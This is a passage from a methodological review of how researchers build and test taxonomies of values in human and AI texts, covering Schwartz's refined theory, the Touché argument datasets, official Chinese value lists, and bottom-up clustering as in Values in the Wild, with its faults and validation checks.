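Schwartz and colleagues checked whether the definition of each of the ten values contained more than one idea, and whether people's answers to earlier questionnaires, in 344 samples from 83 countries, separated those ideas. Self-direction met both conditions and was split. The definition of stimulation includes excitement, novelty and challenge, but the answers didn't separate them, so it remained a single value. The answers also showed that some questions meant to measure tradition measured humility, which the definition of tradition had not included. Questions about health clustered with neither kind of security. The researchers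 suspected that health was a separate value whose meaning differs between cultures, but it is not listed separately among the 19 values.

Splitting a value into narrower ones is worth the extra work when the narrower values differ in what they predict. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared more about societal security were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, but caring about personal security did not predict that opinion. A coder who recorded only "security" in speeches about immigration would miss this difference.

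### What the questionnaires support

To test the refined circle, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 6,059 people in ten countries, about two thirds of them students. Participants read 57 one-sentence descriptions of what somebody wants in life, three for each value, and rated how much that person was like them. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, which places two items close together on a map if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too.

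After the researchers dropped nine items that had worked badly, the map looked much as the theory predicts. In 80% of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had a region to themselves, and in every sample all 19 fell into the predicted group out of four. The researchers had started the scaling procedure from the predicted circle, which could have biased the map towards that shape, but a standard starting point gave very similar results.

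The data supported the exact order of the values less well. Benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15 samples, except for one part of universalism in three of them. This puts benevolence next to self-direction, whereas the theory had placed it near humility and conformity. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so two values drawn directly opposite each other are not necessarily the ones most in conflict. The evidence for the four groups is stronger than the evidence that any two particular values are neighbours.

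### Why texts may not form a circle

In a questionnaire, every respondent rates every value, and the circle summarises which ratings rise and fall together across people. In texts, opposing values can appear together because the topic involves both. Suppose that a coder labels 100 chatbot answers. Fifty are about changing jobs, and in each the chatbot weighs security against stimulation. The other 50 are cake recipes that express neither value. Every answer gets both labels or neither, so the labels have a correlation of +1, although the theory places the values in opposing groups. Coding whether an answer supports or opposes each value helps when the answer supports one at the expense of the other, but a lot of advice supports both ("save first, but do meet the founders").

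Real arguments also mix values from different parts of the circle. Kiesel and colleagues divided the circle into two halves, values with a personal focus and values with a social focus. In their test set of American arguments, each half applied to 85% of arguments on average, so roughly 70% or more must have involved both. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from debates on the motion "Love is a necessity for humanity". The human speakers concentrated on universalism and benevolence, which are next to each other on the circle, while R-Debater, an AI system for writing debate speeches, appealed to values from all four groups.

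The circle does appear in language models' questionnaire answers, at least when researchers tell the models what to value. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who gives high priority to one of the ten values, such as power, and gave them one of Schwartz's questionnaires. All seven produced the circle, averaging between 0.74 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human pattern. But the prompts contained Schwartz's own descriptions of the values, so the result mainly shows that the models can answer as a person with a given priority would. It is weak evidence about how they write when nobody has assigned them a value.

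Han and colleagues found a similar pattern inside a model. For each of the ten values, they isolated the direction in the model's internal activity that was present both when it expressed the value unprompted and when a prompt told it to. These shared directions clustered by Schwartz's groups, but the differences between prompted and unprompted expression did not form a circle. The model seems to represent related values in related ways, but this doesn't show whether those values appear together in its answers.

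Researchers often label texts without using the circle. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), a study of political texts, has systems predict each of the 19 values as a separate yes-or-no question and uses the circle only to orient readers. This is safer than inferring from the circle that a text in favour of security is against stimulation. The circle is still useful for writing definitions, because it shows which values coders are likely to confuse.

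### From a survey to 54 values

Questionnaire items are written for people who rate themselves, so they need some adaptation before researchers can use them to label arguments. Kiesel and colleagues began with 45 specific values from Schwartz's survey, such as being creative and having good health. They compared these with Rokeach's list, the Life Values Inventory (used in counselling) and the World Values Survey (an international opinion survey). After checking the lists against a sample of their arguments, they added nine values, for a total of 54.

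Kiesel and colleagues placed seven of the nine values in Schwartz and colleagues' existing categories. For example, they put having privacy under self-direction of action and having a comfortable life under personal security. The other two values, being logical and having an objective view, did not clearly fit any existing category, so they created a twentieth, *universalism: objectivity*, between tolerance and self-direction of thought.

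Every value begins with "be" or "have" so that it fits into a test question. Coders imagined that someone had put forward the argument and was then asked why that was good. They then judged whether the answer could be, for example, "because it is good to be creative" or "because it is good to have privacy". Coders can use this test to decide borderline cases, because it counts only values that could justify the argument and excludes those the argument merely mentions.

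The coders could also report missing values, and made 48 suggestions, including "be fair" and "be modern". For most of these, Kiesel and colleagues found one or more existing values that covered the idea, and concluded that they should extend the descriptions instead of the list. That is reasonable for "be fair", which is close to "be just". But someone who has built a scheme can nearly always fit a new value into it, so this is a weak test of whether the list is complete. Adding values has no natural stopping point either, and Kiesel and colleagues point out that one could go as far as "have no broken legs".

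Later projects used less and less of the taxonomy. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) enlarged the collection to 9,324 arguments in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, and still had three people judge each argument for all 54 values. The competition built on this dataset scored only the 20 categories. The 2024 Touché competition replaced these with the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory, which do not include objectivity. The labels matched the published theory again, but the two values that had been hardest to fit into it no longer had a category, even though being logical applied to 8% of the American arguments and having an objective view to 13%.

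Written definitions help classifiers as well as human coders. *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Fang, Fang and Nguyen, 2023) describes an entry to the first of these competitions, a classifier trained on statements of what each category covers. Achievement, for instance, includes being ambitious, capable and courageous. Using statements from the coders' instructions raised the classifier's average F1 from 0.39 to 0.45.

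### Placing new labels by vote

People who build a top-down scheme often need to fit existing texts or labels into it. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) does this for several theories, including Schwartz's, with a panel of seven language models. For each item, every model votes for one branch at the top of the hierarchy. A branch wins if it gets at least five votes or leads the next by at least two. If none does, the models vote again with "neutral" as an extra option, and an item that most of them call neutral goes no further. People decide the remaining cases after seeing the models' votes. The panel then votes on the branches below the winner, and so on to the bottom.

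Suppose four models assign "modesty" to self-transcendence and three assign it to conservation. Because the lead is only one vote, the models vote again, and a person decides if the split persists. Humility is the obvious value to map modesty to, but Kim and colleagues list humility under both groups, following Schwartz and colleagues, who placed it on the border between them. Modesty will therefore probably be coded as humility whatever the decision, but its macro group depends on that decision. Hedonism and face also have two parents. These overlaps arise from turning a circle of values into a tree, and anyone who reports results by group should say which group each of the three values was assigned to.

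The procedure is cheap and records every vote, but it does not require a majority. Conservation has five branches, so three of the seven votes can win there if no other branch gets more than two. The panel only moves downwards, so it cannot correct a mistake made near the top. If it chose correctly 90% of the time at each of three levels, only 0.9³, or 73%, of items would reach the right place. The seven models' votes are also not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text and may share a misreading.

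The method is also poorly suited to finding gaps in a theory. A label such as *clarity* has no natural place among Schwartz's values. The panel would either force it into the nearest branch or call it neutral and drop it. Either way, the finished taxonomy would not show that something was missing.

### Official lists and tiers of social scale

Some top-down schemes start from a government's list instead of a psychological theory. One such list is China's twelve core socialist values. Four are goals for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four apply to society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four apply to the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship). For *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) consulted experts to expand the twelve into 50 derived values, which they used to organise 257,609 short rules of conduct for testing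 and training language models.

The three sets sort values by social scale rather than generality, although they look like a macro tier. Replacing *patriotism* with the category above it gives "individual", which identifies whom the value is addressed to and isn't a broader value. It doesn't identify who benefits, since patriotism is a duty of individuals towards the nation. Schwartz's distinction between personal and social focus, by contrast, depends on whose outcomes are at stake, so two studies could both report a share of "personal" values but measure different things. The step from 12 core values to 50 derived ones goes from general to specific, so C-VARC combines both kinds of tier in one hierarchy.

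The corpus is unevenly spread across the three sets. Wu and colleagues attribute this to two English-language collections that mostly describe how individuals should behave. These collections supplied 27% of the rules before the final checks. Wu and colleagues also filtered out or rewrote rules that conflicted with the official values. The corpus is suitable for testing whether a model follows the official values, but how often a value appears in it does not show what people in China care about.

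Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *ABench*, drew on official frameworks and sociological literature for another Chinese scheme, this time grouped by subject. It has 16 core values in three groups:

- **Social order**: human rights, freedom, democracy, equality, integrity, rule of law and justice.
- **Survival guarantee**: security, peace, health and environmental protection.
- **Civilization progress**: development, civility, benevolence, dedication and harmony.

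Yang and colleagues divided these into 158 derived values, up to four levels deep. One path runs from *survival guarantee* through *security* and *national security* to *territorial security*. They had experts write 2,895 questions designed to elicit answers that violate one of the values.

The 158 derived values are divided unevenly. Equality has 21 and health has three, while social order accounts for 96. If a coder picked derived values at random, equality would come up seven times as often as health. In any scheme like this, a raw count of specific labels partly measures how finely the builders divided each branch. Social order also accounts for 62% of the questions, so Yang and colleagues averaged the results over the three groups as well as over all questions. The 16 models they tested ranked in the same order both ways.

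ABench also shows that a category can share a name with one of Schwartz's values but differ in meaning. In one of its benevolence questions, an ageing football captain demands a guaranteed place in the team. Schwartz defines benevolence as devotion to the people one is close to, so a coder using his definitions would more likely choose achievement or face. Yang and colleagues say their taxonomy reflects cultural and regulatory expectations in China, not universal ethics. That limit is reasonable for a test of compliance, but it makes the taxonomy a poor choice for describing the values expressed in texts in general.

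### What a theory leaves out

The best reason to start from a theory is that it allows comparison. Li and colleagues coded AI and human debates with the same ten values, so they could compare the two. The human debates drew on 4.9 of the values on average, and the AI debates on 5.4 to 5.6. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that models and people wrote for stories. The models' morals expressed Schwartz's values more often overall, but they over-represented common ones such as security and under-represented power, achievement and hedonism. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the ten values to compare models' questionnaire answers with people's. Kiesel and colleagues linked 41 of their 54 values to the World Values Survey, so that researchers can compare the values a region's arguments appeal to with those that people there say matter to them.

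A theory's list of values may be incomplete, however. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* reports three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, that support adding animal welfare to the refined theory's 19 values. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ten values can't cover every religious, cultural or specialist value in a debate.

The gap is wider for assistants. Huang and colleagues found that helpfulness and professionalism were the most common AI values in Claude's conversations, and that clarity and thoroughness were also common. Helpfulness can go under benevolence, but Schwartz's scheme has no good place for the other three. Achievement seems closest, but in 2012 Schwartz and colleagues narrowed it to being judged successful by others and dropped competence from the definition, so it doesn't fit an assistant that explains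 a tax form clearly without seeking admiration. Analytical rigour might go under self-direction of thought, but that value concerns the freedom to develop one's ideas, and rigour is closer to a constraint on them.

Forcing labels into a theory's categories when they don't fit can badly distort a value profile. Suppose that 10 of 100 labels belong under achievement and another 30 concern clarity or rigour. If coders file all 40 under achievement, it will account for 40% of the labels instead of 10%, and readers will mistake the model's careful explanations for an emphasis on success.

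A defender of the theory can reply that it should leave out standards such as clarity. Schwartz's values are goals that guide a life across situations, whereas clarity is a standard for doing one job well. Counting clarity, like counting ordinary politeness, reveals little about how models differ. Clarity also tends to serve some further goal. Clear instructions for taking a medicine protect the patient, for example, so a coder could record security instead of clarity.

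This reply is right about a general theory of human values, but it is much less convincing as a rule for coding what assistants write. An assistant does its job in almost every conversation, so the standards of that job apply in nearly all its situations. These standards also guide choices. For example, a fully rigorous answer may be too long to be clear, and two models can resolve that conflict differently. Some of these standards also apply to people. Kiesel and colleagues had to add logic and objectivity to describe arguments written by ordinary people, which suggests that Schwartz's list covers values related to reasoning poorly, whoever the author is.

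A sensible compromise is to keep the theory's categories unchanged, so that results can be compared with other studies, and to add a separate branch for standards of reasoning and service. Coders in the pilot should also have a "none of these" option and, when they use it, write down their own name for the value. The theory is probably adequate for those texts if coders use this option for 2% of labels, but if they use it for 30%, the added branch needs more categories, and the coders' own names are a better guide to choosing them than the theory is.

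## Building a taxonomy from the texts themselves

When coders keep choosing "none of these" from a theory's list of values, a researcher can build a new list from the texts instead. The coders, now usually language models, name the values in their own words, and the researcher then groups the names. This bottom-up method suits texts that express values theorists didn't have in mind, such as a chatbot's advice on a tax form. But the researcher still has to decide how many groups to use and how many levels the hierarchy should have, and these decisions are easy to overlook when they are settings in a program.

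### The procedure

Most bottom-up studies follow some or all of these steps:

1. Extract short labels from each text, such as *financial security*.
2. Merge labels that differ only in wording, such as *financial security* and *security of finances*.
3. Turn each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Cluster the embeddings, so that labels with similar numbers end up together.
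5. Name each cluster.
6. Assign each label to the named cluster that fits it best, which may not be the one it started in.
7. Treat the clusters as labels and repeat steps 3 to 6 until only a few broad groups remain.
8. Read through the tree and correct it by hand.

The embeddings come from a model that has learned which words occur in similar contexts, so *prudence* and *caution* get similar numbers. Researchers usually measure how similar two embeddings are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

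K-means is a common way to cluster embeddings. The researcher picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each label to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its labels, and repeats both steps until no label changes cluster. It returns k clusters even if the labels don't fall naturally into k groups.

Researchers sometimes skip the merging step, which can change a ranking. Huang and colleagues list both *clarity* (2.2% of conversations) and *clear communication* (1.4%) among the ten most common human values. If merged, the two could reach 3.6%, just below *authenticity*, which leads the list at 3.8%.

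### From 3,307 labels to five groups

A privacy rule removed any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so the 3,307 AI values in *Values in the Wild* exclude the very rarest. To arrange them, Huang and colleagues used an algorithm from *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's system for studying conversations without having people read them. The algorithm builds the tree one level at a time, from the bottom up:

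1. An embedding model turns each label into 768 numbers. At higher levels, it does the same for each cluster's name and description.
2. K-means sorts the labels into neighbourhoods, with an average of 40 labels in each.
3. For each neighbourhood, Claude reads the labels inside it and the nearest ones outside it, and proposes broader categories.
4. Claude merges proposals from different neighbourhoods that duplicate each other.
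5. Claude assigns each label to the one category that fits it best. The categories appear in random order, so that their position in the list doesn't bias the choice.
6. Claude writes a new name and description for each category, based on the labels it actually received.

K-means only decides which labels Claude sees together, a step needed because the whole list might not fit into one prompt. At 40 labels each, 3,307 labels make about 83 neighbourhoods. By the last round only 26 clusters remain, which fit into one neighbourhood, so no k-means split is needed. *Clio* reports that standard algorithms that build a hierarchy from distances alone gave worse results.

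The researcher sets the number of levels, *L*, and the number of groups at the top. A formula then sets a target for each level in between, by shrinking the number of clusters in the same proportion at every step:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n_l is the number of clusters at one level and n_(l−1) is the number at the level below. Huang and colleagues asked for 5 top groups and 4 levels, so the ratio is (5/3,307)^(1/3), or about 0.115. Each level should have about 11.5% as many clusters as the one below it.

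| Level | Formula | Obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 3,307 | 3,307 |
| First-level clusters | 380 | 266 |
| Second-level clusters | 44 | 26 |
| Top groups | 5 | 5 |

The middle levels came out smaller than the formula predicts, probably because the targets are loose. The prompts in *Clio* let Claude propose anything from half to one and a half times the target, and both middle levels, at 266 and 26, are within that range. Chen and colleagues used the same algorithm on 2,288 values from Reddit dilemmas, with 4 groups at the top. The formula predicts 276 and 33 groups for their middle levels, and they obtained 175 and 33.

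Nothing in the conversations called for five groups. Had Huang and colleagues asked for ten, the formula would have given 478 and 69 clusters in the middle, and with three levels instead of four it would have given a single middle level of 129. They write of identifying five primary domains of AI values, but the number five was an instruction to the program. What the study did find out is how Claude sorts these labels when it has to make five groups, and how often each group then occurs:

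| Group | Share of all value occurrences | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality and getting things done |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge, logic and careful reasoning |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression and wellbeing |

The tree's categories mostly reflect the variety of Claude's vocabulary, while a few everyday words have a large effect on the percentages. The algorithm has Claude sort each label once, however common it is, and three quarters of the labels (about 2,480) each occur in less than 0.04% of conversations. At an average of four values per conversation, these rare labels can account for at most a quarter of all occurrences. Five common labels (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness)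 account for nearly another quarter.

After the last round, Huang and colleagues read every cluster and rewrote names and descriptions that were unclear, wordy or wrong. They also compared the tree with older theories and concluded that every value on Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists seems to have an equivalent in it. But a rough match is easy to find among 3,307 labels. For instance, they match Schwartz's *stimulation* with "Playfulness and humor", although he meant excitement and challenge, which humor need not involve. Conversely, few of the theories they examined had a place for values like "logical coherence".

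### One list for people and models

That tree contains only AI values, so it can't show whether people appeal to the same ones. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built a single list of values from both people and AI. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 51,776 judgements from other users, with the reasons given. They then had language models judge the same dilemmas as many times as people had, and give reasons too.

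The researchers used Kaleido, a language model built to name the values in a text, to extract values from the reasons. It returned 3,783 different expressions, many of them too specific to count, such as "emotional well-being of Michael". The researchers embedded the expressions and applied agglomerative clustering, which starts with each expression in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. They stopped at 73 clusters and had GPT-4o-mini name each one. Five annotators then independently moved expressions, removed incoherent ones and merged overlapping clusters, which left a flat list of 60 values. Four of the five proposed the same final list, but all five had started from the same 73 clusters.

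They chose 73 because it gave the best silhouette score, which compares a label's average distance to its own cluster (*a*) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (*b*):

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. The best score was 0.09, so a typical label was only about 9% closer to its own cluster than to the next nearest one. The values had no clear gaps between them in the embedding space, and 60 or 90 clusters might have worked about as well. The annotators probably contributed most to making the list usable.

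Even so, the final list has overlaps. It includes both *welfare* and *well-being*, and it has separate entries for *care*, *compassion*, *nurturing*, *consideration* and *thoughtfulness*. The published version also has 59 entries instead of 60. *Honesty* is missing, though it is among the ten most common values for both people and models. *Self-care*, *protection*, *prosperity* and *emotionality* also appear in the results but not on the list. Anyone reusing a taxonomy needs the exact list and a file that maps each original expression to its category.

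The main finding is that models express a narrower range of values than people do. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they expressed, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' values and 5.5% of people's. Both top-ten totals depend on how broad the categories are, and merging *freedom* and *self-reliance* into *autonomy* would raise them. But the same categories apply to both groups, and a gap this large would probably remain if the categories were drawn differently.

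### Grouping values by how they vary together

Clustering groups labels with similar meanings. Psychologists who study the vocabulary of values have traditionally collected value words from dictionaries, asked people to rate how important each one is to them, and instead grouped the words whose ratings correlate. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to language models in five steps.

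A model breaks texts into short statements that each reveal a value. The researchers call these statements perceptions. One example is "Acting generously by giving found money to a police officer."

Kaleido identifies the values behind each perception, which in this example are honesty and altruism. Combining the values it identified with a set of value words from an earlier study produced 1,183 different values.

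**Filtering.** When two values overlap strongly in wording or embedding, the program keeps the more frequent one. This left 123.

The 693 subjects were 33 language models, each under 21 system prompts. Each subject answered 123 requests for advice, one written for each value. Another model scored how far the answers supported or opposed every value.

Principal component analysis can organize the values into a system by finding a few factors that account for most of the variation in their scores. Each value has a *loading* on each factor. The loading is close to 1 if the value and the factor rise together, and close to −1 if one rises as the other falls.

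Ye and colleagues kept five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. A plot of how much each additional factor added suggested five or six, and they chose five because those were reliable. They also dropped values that didn't load clearly on one factor, which left 92 of the 123 values.

Clustering by meaning would not produce these groups. *Accuracy* is under social responsibility, with empathy and teamwork, while *logic* is under rationality. Subjects that scored high on accuracy also tended to score high on empathy, perhaps because the more capable models did better at both. *Safety* is part of the risk-taking factor because subjects that favoured boldness gave safety little weight, and its negative loading (−0.65) shows that it is opposed to risk-taking.

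The weakness is the choice of subjects. Of the 21 system prompts, 20 told the model to emphasise particular values, and an earlier team had based them on Schwartz's theory. Ye and colleagues reply that favouring one value doesn't affect how the others relate to each other, and that their factors correlate only weakly or moderately with Schwartz's values. The first point is doubtful, because a prompt that tells a model to value security will probably raise its scores for stability and tradition and lower its score for adventure, and 660 of the 693 subjects had such prompts. Some of the correlations are also more than moderate, such as −0.78 between risk-taking and security. The opposition between risk-taking and rule-following could partly be Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation, introduced by the prompts.

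### Working from both ends

Researchers can combine theory and texts. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to do so. In the bottom-up step, a language model extracts themes as whole sentences. Each theme is an observation ("Colostrum boosts newborns' immune systems"), an evaluation ("Hospitals in urban areas are corrupt") or an agenda ("Mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns"). In the top-down step, a second model takes each theme, or any statement the researcher supplies, and judges whether a given text agrees with it, contradicts it or does neither.

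They tried this on 50 interviews from India about why a mother might give a newborn colostrum (the first breast milk) or cow's milk. Both sides believed that mother's milk is healthy, but one side considered colostrum dirty. A label such as *infant health* would have covered both positions and hidden the dispute. However, whole sentences are hard to aggregate. "Colostrum is dirty" has no obvious place in a taxonomy that also covers opinions about corporate tax, so the method is better for mapping one debate than for comparing many.

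A more recent paper, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), keeps a hierarchy in its taxonomy of topics where cultural values come up. The researchers began with broad domains informed by theory and divided them into everyday subtopics. They then clustered a pool of real questions and compared each cluster's distinctive words with the existing subtopics. When GPT-4.1 assigned the questions to topics, it could propose a new category if none fitted. The same order would also suit a taxonomy of values, because the theory keeps the top tier comparable with other studies and the texts show what the theory lacks.

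### What goes wrong in clustering

A language model can find a sensible name for almost any set of labels, so a tree with sensible names may still contain bad clusters. The faults below are easier to find by reading the labels inside a cluster than by reading its name.

#### Opposites end up together

Embedding models learn from context, and opposites appear in much the same contexts, as in "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" (*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*, 2026). In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) found that pairs of synonyms and pairs of antonyms had much the same cosine similarities. Ordinary clustering relies on distance, so it misses the difference too. The embeddings do contain the difference, however. With the embedding model that Russo and colleagues used, a small neural network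 trained on labelled pairs distinguished synonyms from antonyms about 85% of the time. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) likewise reports that a purpose-built probe can recover the distinction from a model's internal activity, while cosine similarity misses it.

Grouping opposing values in one cluster can hide differences between chatbots. Suppose *boldness* and *caution* are grouped in a cluster that a model names "attitudes to risk". If one chatbot expresses boldness 30 times and caution 10 times, and another does the reverse, both score 40 on attitudes to risk. Two warning signs of this problem are a neutral cluster name, such as one starting with "attitudes to" or "approaches to", and a set of values that no single piece of advice could support at once.

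Stricter similarity thresholds often don't separate synonyms from opposites, or from siblings such as *cat* and *dog*. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* when they grouped 15 million Turkish terms by meaning. They trained a classifier to tell these three relations apart and applied it before clustering. Of the 1.3 billion pairs that embeddings had rated as similar, only 520 million passed both the classifier and a consistency check. A value taxonomy is small enough for a language model to check every pair within a cluster in the same way.

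The algorithm behind *Values in the Wild* is less prone to this fault because Claude reads the labels before assigning them, but it has a milder version. The assignment prompt in *Clio* requires a parent for every cluster, and the descriptions of the five top groups are all favourable. "Amorality" and "dominance" therefore count towards the share of a group that sounds benign. They are too rare to change the percentages, but a reader who sees only the top tier wouldn't know they were there.

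#### Chains of small steps

An algorithm that joins neighbours one at a time can put words with nearly opposite meanings in one cluster. For example, it could group *thrift* with *luxury* because *thrift* is close to *simplicity*, *simplicity* to *elegance*, and *elegance* to *luxury*. Tosun and colleagues give a Turkish chain that runs from *hot* through *spicy* and *pain* to *depression*. Comparing the two labels that are farthest apart in a cluster reveals this fault. Tosun and colleagues prevent it by admitting a word to a cluster only if it is a synonym of more than 51% of the words already there. In the first example, *luxury* would match only one of the other three words, so it would be left out.

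#### One word, several senses

*Autonomy* can mean a patient's right to refuse treatment, a team's freedom to organise its work or a learner's growing independence. The word alone has one embedding, so it gets one place in the tree whichever meaning the coder intended. A researcher can find such cases by taking a common label, reading ten of the texts coded with it and checking whether they all belong under the same parent.

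Longer labels make it clearer which sense of a value is meant. Claude returned "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" as separate values, which Huang and colleagues see as a strength of having thousands of labels. But the extra word also changes the label's embedding. "Patient autonomy" may be grouped with "patient wellbeing" instead of "personal autonomy", and the cluster then represents hospitals more than a value. A cluster named after a setting or profession usually indicates this problem. At the extreme, long labels become as specific as "Michael's emotional well-being". A short label with a one-sentence definition is probably the best compromise, because the definition fixes the sense while the label stays general enough to count.

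#### Two suitable parents

Patient autonomy could reasonably go under either protective or personal values, but a tree allows each label only one parent. *Clio* prompts Claude to choose the best parent even when several would fit. The more common the label, the more this choice can change the headline result.

Helpfulness appears in 23.4% of Claude's conversations, which is about 5.9% of all value occurrences at four values per conversation. If Claude had filed it under practical values and an editor then moved it to social values because helping involves another person, the practical share would fall from 31.4% to 25.5% and the social share would rise from 21.4% to 27.3%. Social values would then replace practical values as Claude's largest group, even though the conversations were the same.

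Researchers can detect this fault by rerunning the assignment step with the categories in a different order and checking whether any labels move. They should record a second-best parent for the labels that do, at least for the few dozen most common, and report how much the shares would change if it replaced the first. Kim and colleagues address a related problem that arises before the assignment step. They argue that models conflate distinct values when they don't account for how values branch, and they trained an embedding model on value hierarchies to prevent this.

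#### English labels for other languages

*Values in the Wild* used English labels even for conversations in other languages, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that short English keywords may underrepresent other cultures. The Japanese word *omoiyari*, for example, refers to sensing what others need before they ask. In an English list it would probably become *consideration* or *empathy*, and no later step could recover the difference. This would make speakers of different languages seem to share more values than they do.

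The finished tree doesn't show that distinctions were lost, because they never entered it. Researchers can detect the loss only by having a fluent speaker label a sample in the original language and checking whether several of those labels correspond to a single English one. Ye and colleagues worked only in English and list this as a limitation.

#### The vocabulary of the extracting model

A bottom-up taxonomy starts with words that models chose, and the source counts in the study by Ye and colleagues suggest how much the extraction method can matter. In one source, an earlier project had asked models directly for the words that best represented their values, and the 5,151 answers contained 745 different values. In another, Kaleido had labelled statements taken from models' answers, and its 62,762 labels contained only 361 different values. The larger vocabulary was not more complete, since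 by the researchers' similarity test it included nothing close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism.

*Values in the Wild* used Claude to label Claude's own conversations, which could bias the results. Huang and colleagues say that Claude may be predisposed to notice helpfulness because its training emphasises it, but may also understand the principles behind its answers better than another model would. They report that many of the labels fit the "helpful, honest, harmless" framework that guided Claude's training, and take this as evidence that the system generally behaves as intended. But a model trained on that framework also wrote the labels and sorted them into groups, so some of the fit would appear whatever the conversations contained.

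Researchers can expose this fault by having another developer's model label the same texts with the same prompt. If *helpfulness* drops from first place to twentieth, its rank depended on the labeller. The comparison has to come before the clustering, because two trees with five groups each can look alike even when the labels under them differ.

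## Testing whether the tiers hold together

Even if every group in a tree of values has a sensible name, other people might sort the values differently. Four checks help, and all of them take little work compared with recoding 300,000 conversations. First, people who didn't build the tree place a sample of specific values under its broad groups. Second, the researcher reruns the procedure with other settings. Third, the researcher counts the values that the tree doesn't cover and the labels that nobody uses. Fourth, new coders apply the scheme to texts that weren't used to build it.

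### Placing values under the broad groups

Chen and colleagues checked how well clustering had grouped the values in their taxonomy, which they built from Reddit dilemmas. The top groups are *exploration and growth*, *security and stability*, *achievement and impact*, and *benevolence and connection*. They drew 458 of the 2,288 specific values at random, and two authors independently assigned each to a group. The two agreed on 423 values, or 92.4%, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.896. The clustering had put 96.7% of those 423 values in the group that both authors chose.

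The 96.7% agreement between the clustering and the authors excludes the 35 values on which the authors disagreed, which may be why it is higher than their agreement with each other. Those values are probably the hardest to place. A hypothetical value such as *financial independence* could go under security or growth. If the authors disagreed about it, it would be excluded, even though a clustering program would be likely to misplace it.

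The full sample gives a fairer figure. The clustering matched both authors on about 409 values (96.7% of 423), which is 89.3% of 458. That counts every contested value as a miss, which is too strict, because the clustering may have matched one of the two authors. If it always did, its average agreement with an author was

(409 + 35/2) / 458 = 93.1%.

The true figure lies between 89.3% and 93.1%, and the authors agreed with each other on 92.4%, so the clustering placed values about as well as another author would have. This is a good result and easier to defend than 96.7%.

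Other researchers could make the test harder in three ways. First, they could use outside coders, who might agree less because they hadn't already settled on the four groups and edited the category names, as Chen and colleagues had. Second, they could add a "none of these" option. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that four groups are enough, but they had to choose one of the four, so nobody could have reported that a fifth was missing. Third, they could weight the sample by frequency. Every value had the same chance of selection, so a mistake with a common value counted no more than a mistake with a rare one, even though it would affect the results more.

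Chen and colleagues also point out that their four groups correspond to Schwartz's four. This is weak support, because they set the program to make four groups, and GPT-4o, which named the groups, was presumably trained on a lot of text about Schwartz.

Their main finding depends on which group each value is placed in. For each pair of groups, they took the dilemmas that set one against the other and calculated how often a model chose each side. A dilemma is excluded if both of its options fall in the same group, so moving one value changes which dilemmas are included as well as which group a choice counts toward. GPT-4o's preference for growth over security was statistically significant but not by much (p = 0.018), and moving a few values could perhaps undo it. Its preference for growth over connection (p < 0.001) is less likely to be undone this way.

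### Testing the levels in between

This check compares the bottom of the tree with the top and skips the levels between. In Chen and colleagues' tree, *perseverance in love* belongs to *loyalty in relationship*, which belongs to *commitment*, which belongs to *benevolence and connection*. If the program had put *perseverance in love* under *harmony* instead of *commitment*, it might still have reached the right top group, and the check would have counted it as correct. That error would matter because Chen and colleagues use the 33 middle categories, including *commitment*, to describe which values conflict in each forum.

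Value studies rarely test the middle levels of a tree, but researchers have tested them in trees of academic papers. For *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 72 published surveys of research on language models, each with an expert's tree of topics. They gave models the titles and abstracts of the papers in each survey and asked the models to build a tree from scratch. For ten surveys, two annotators who knew the field did the same task without seeing the expert's tree.

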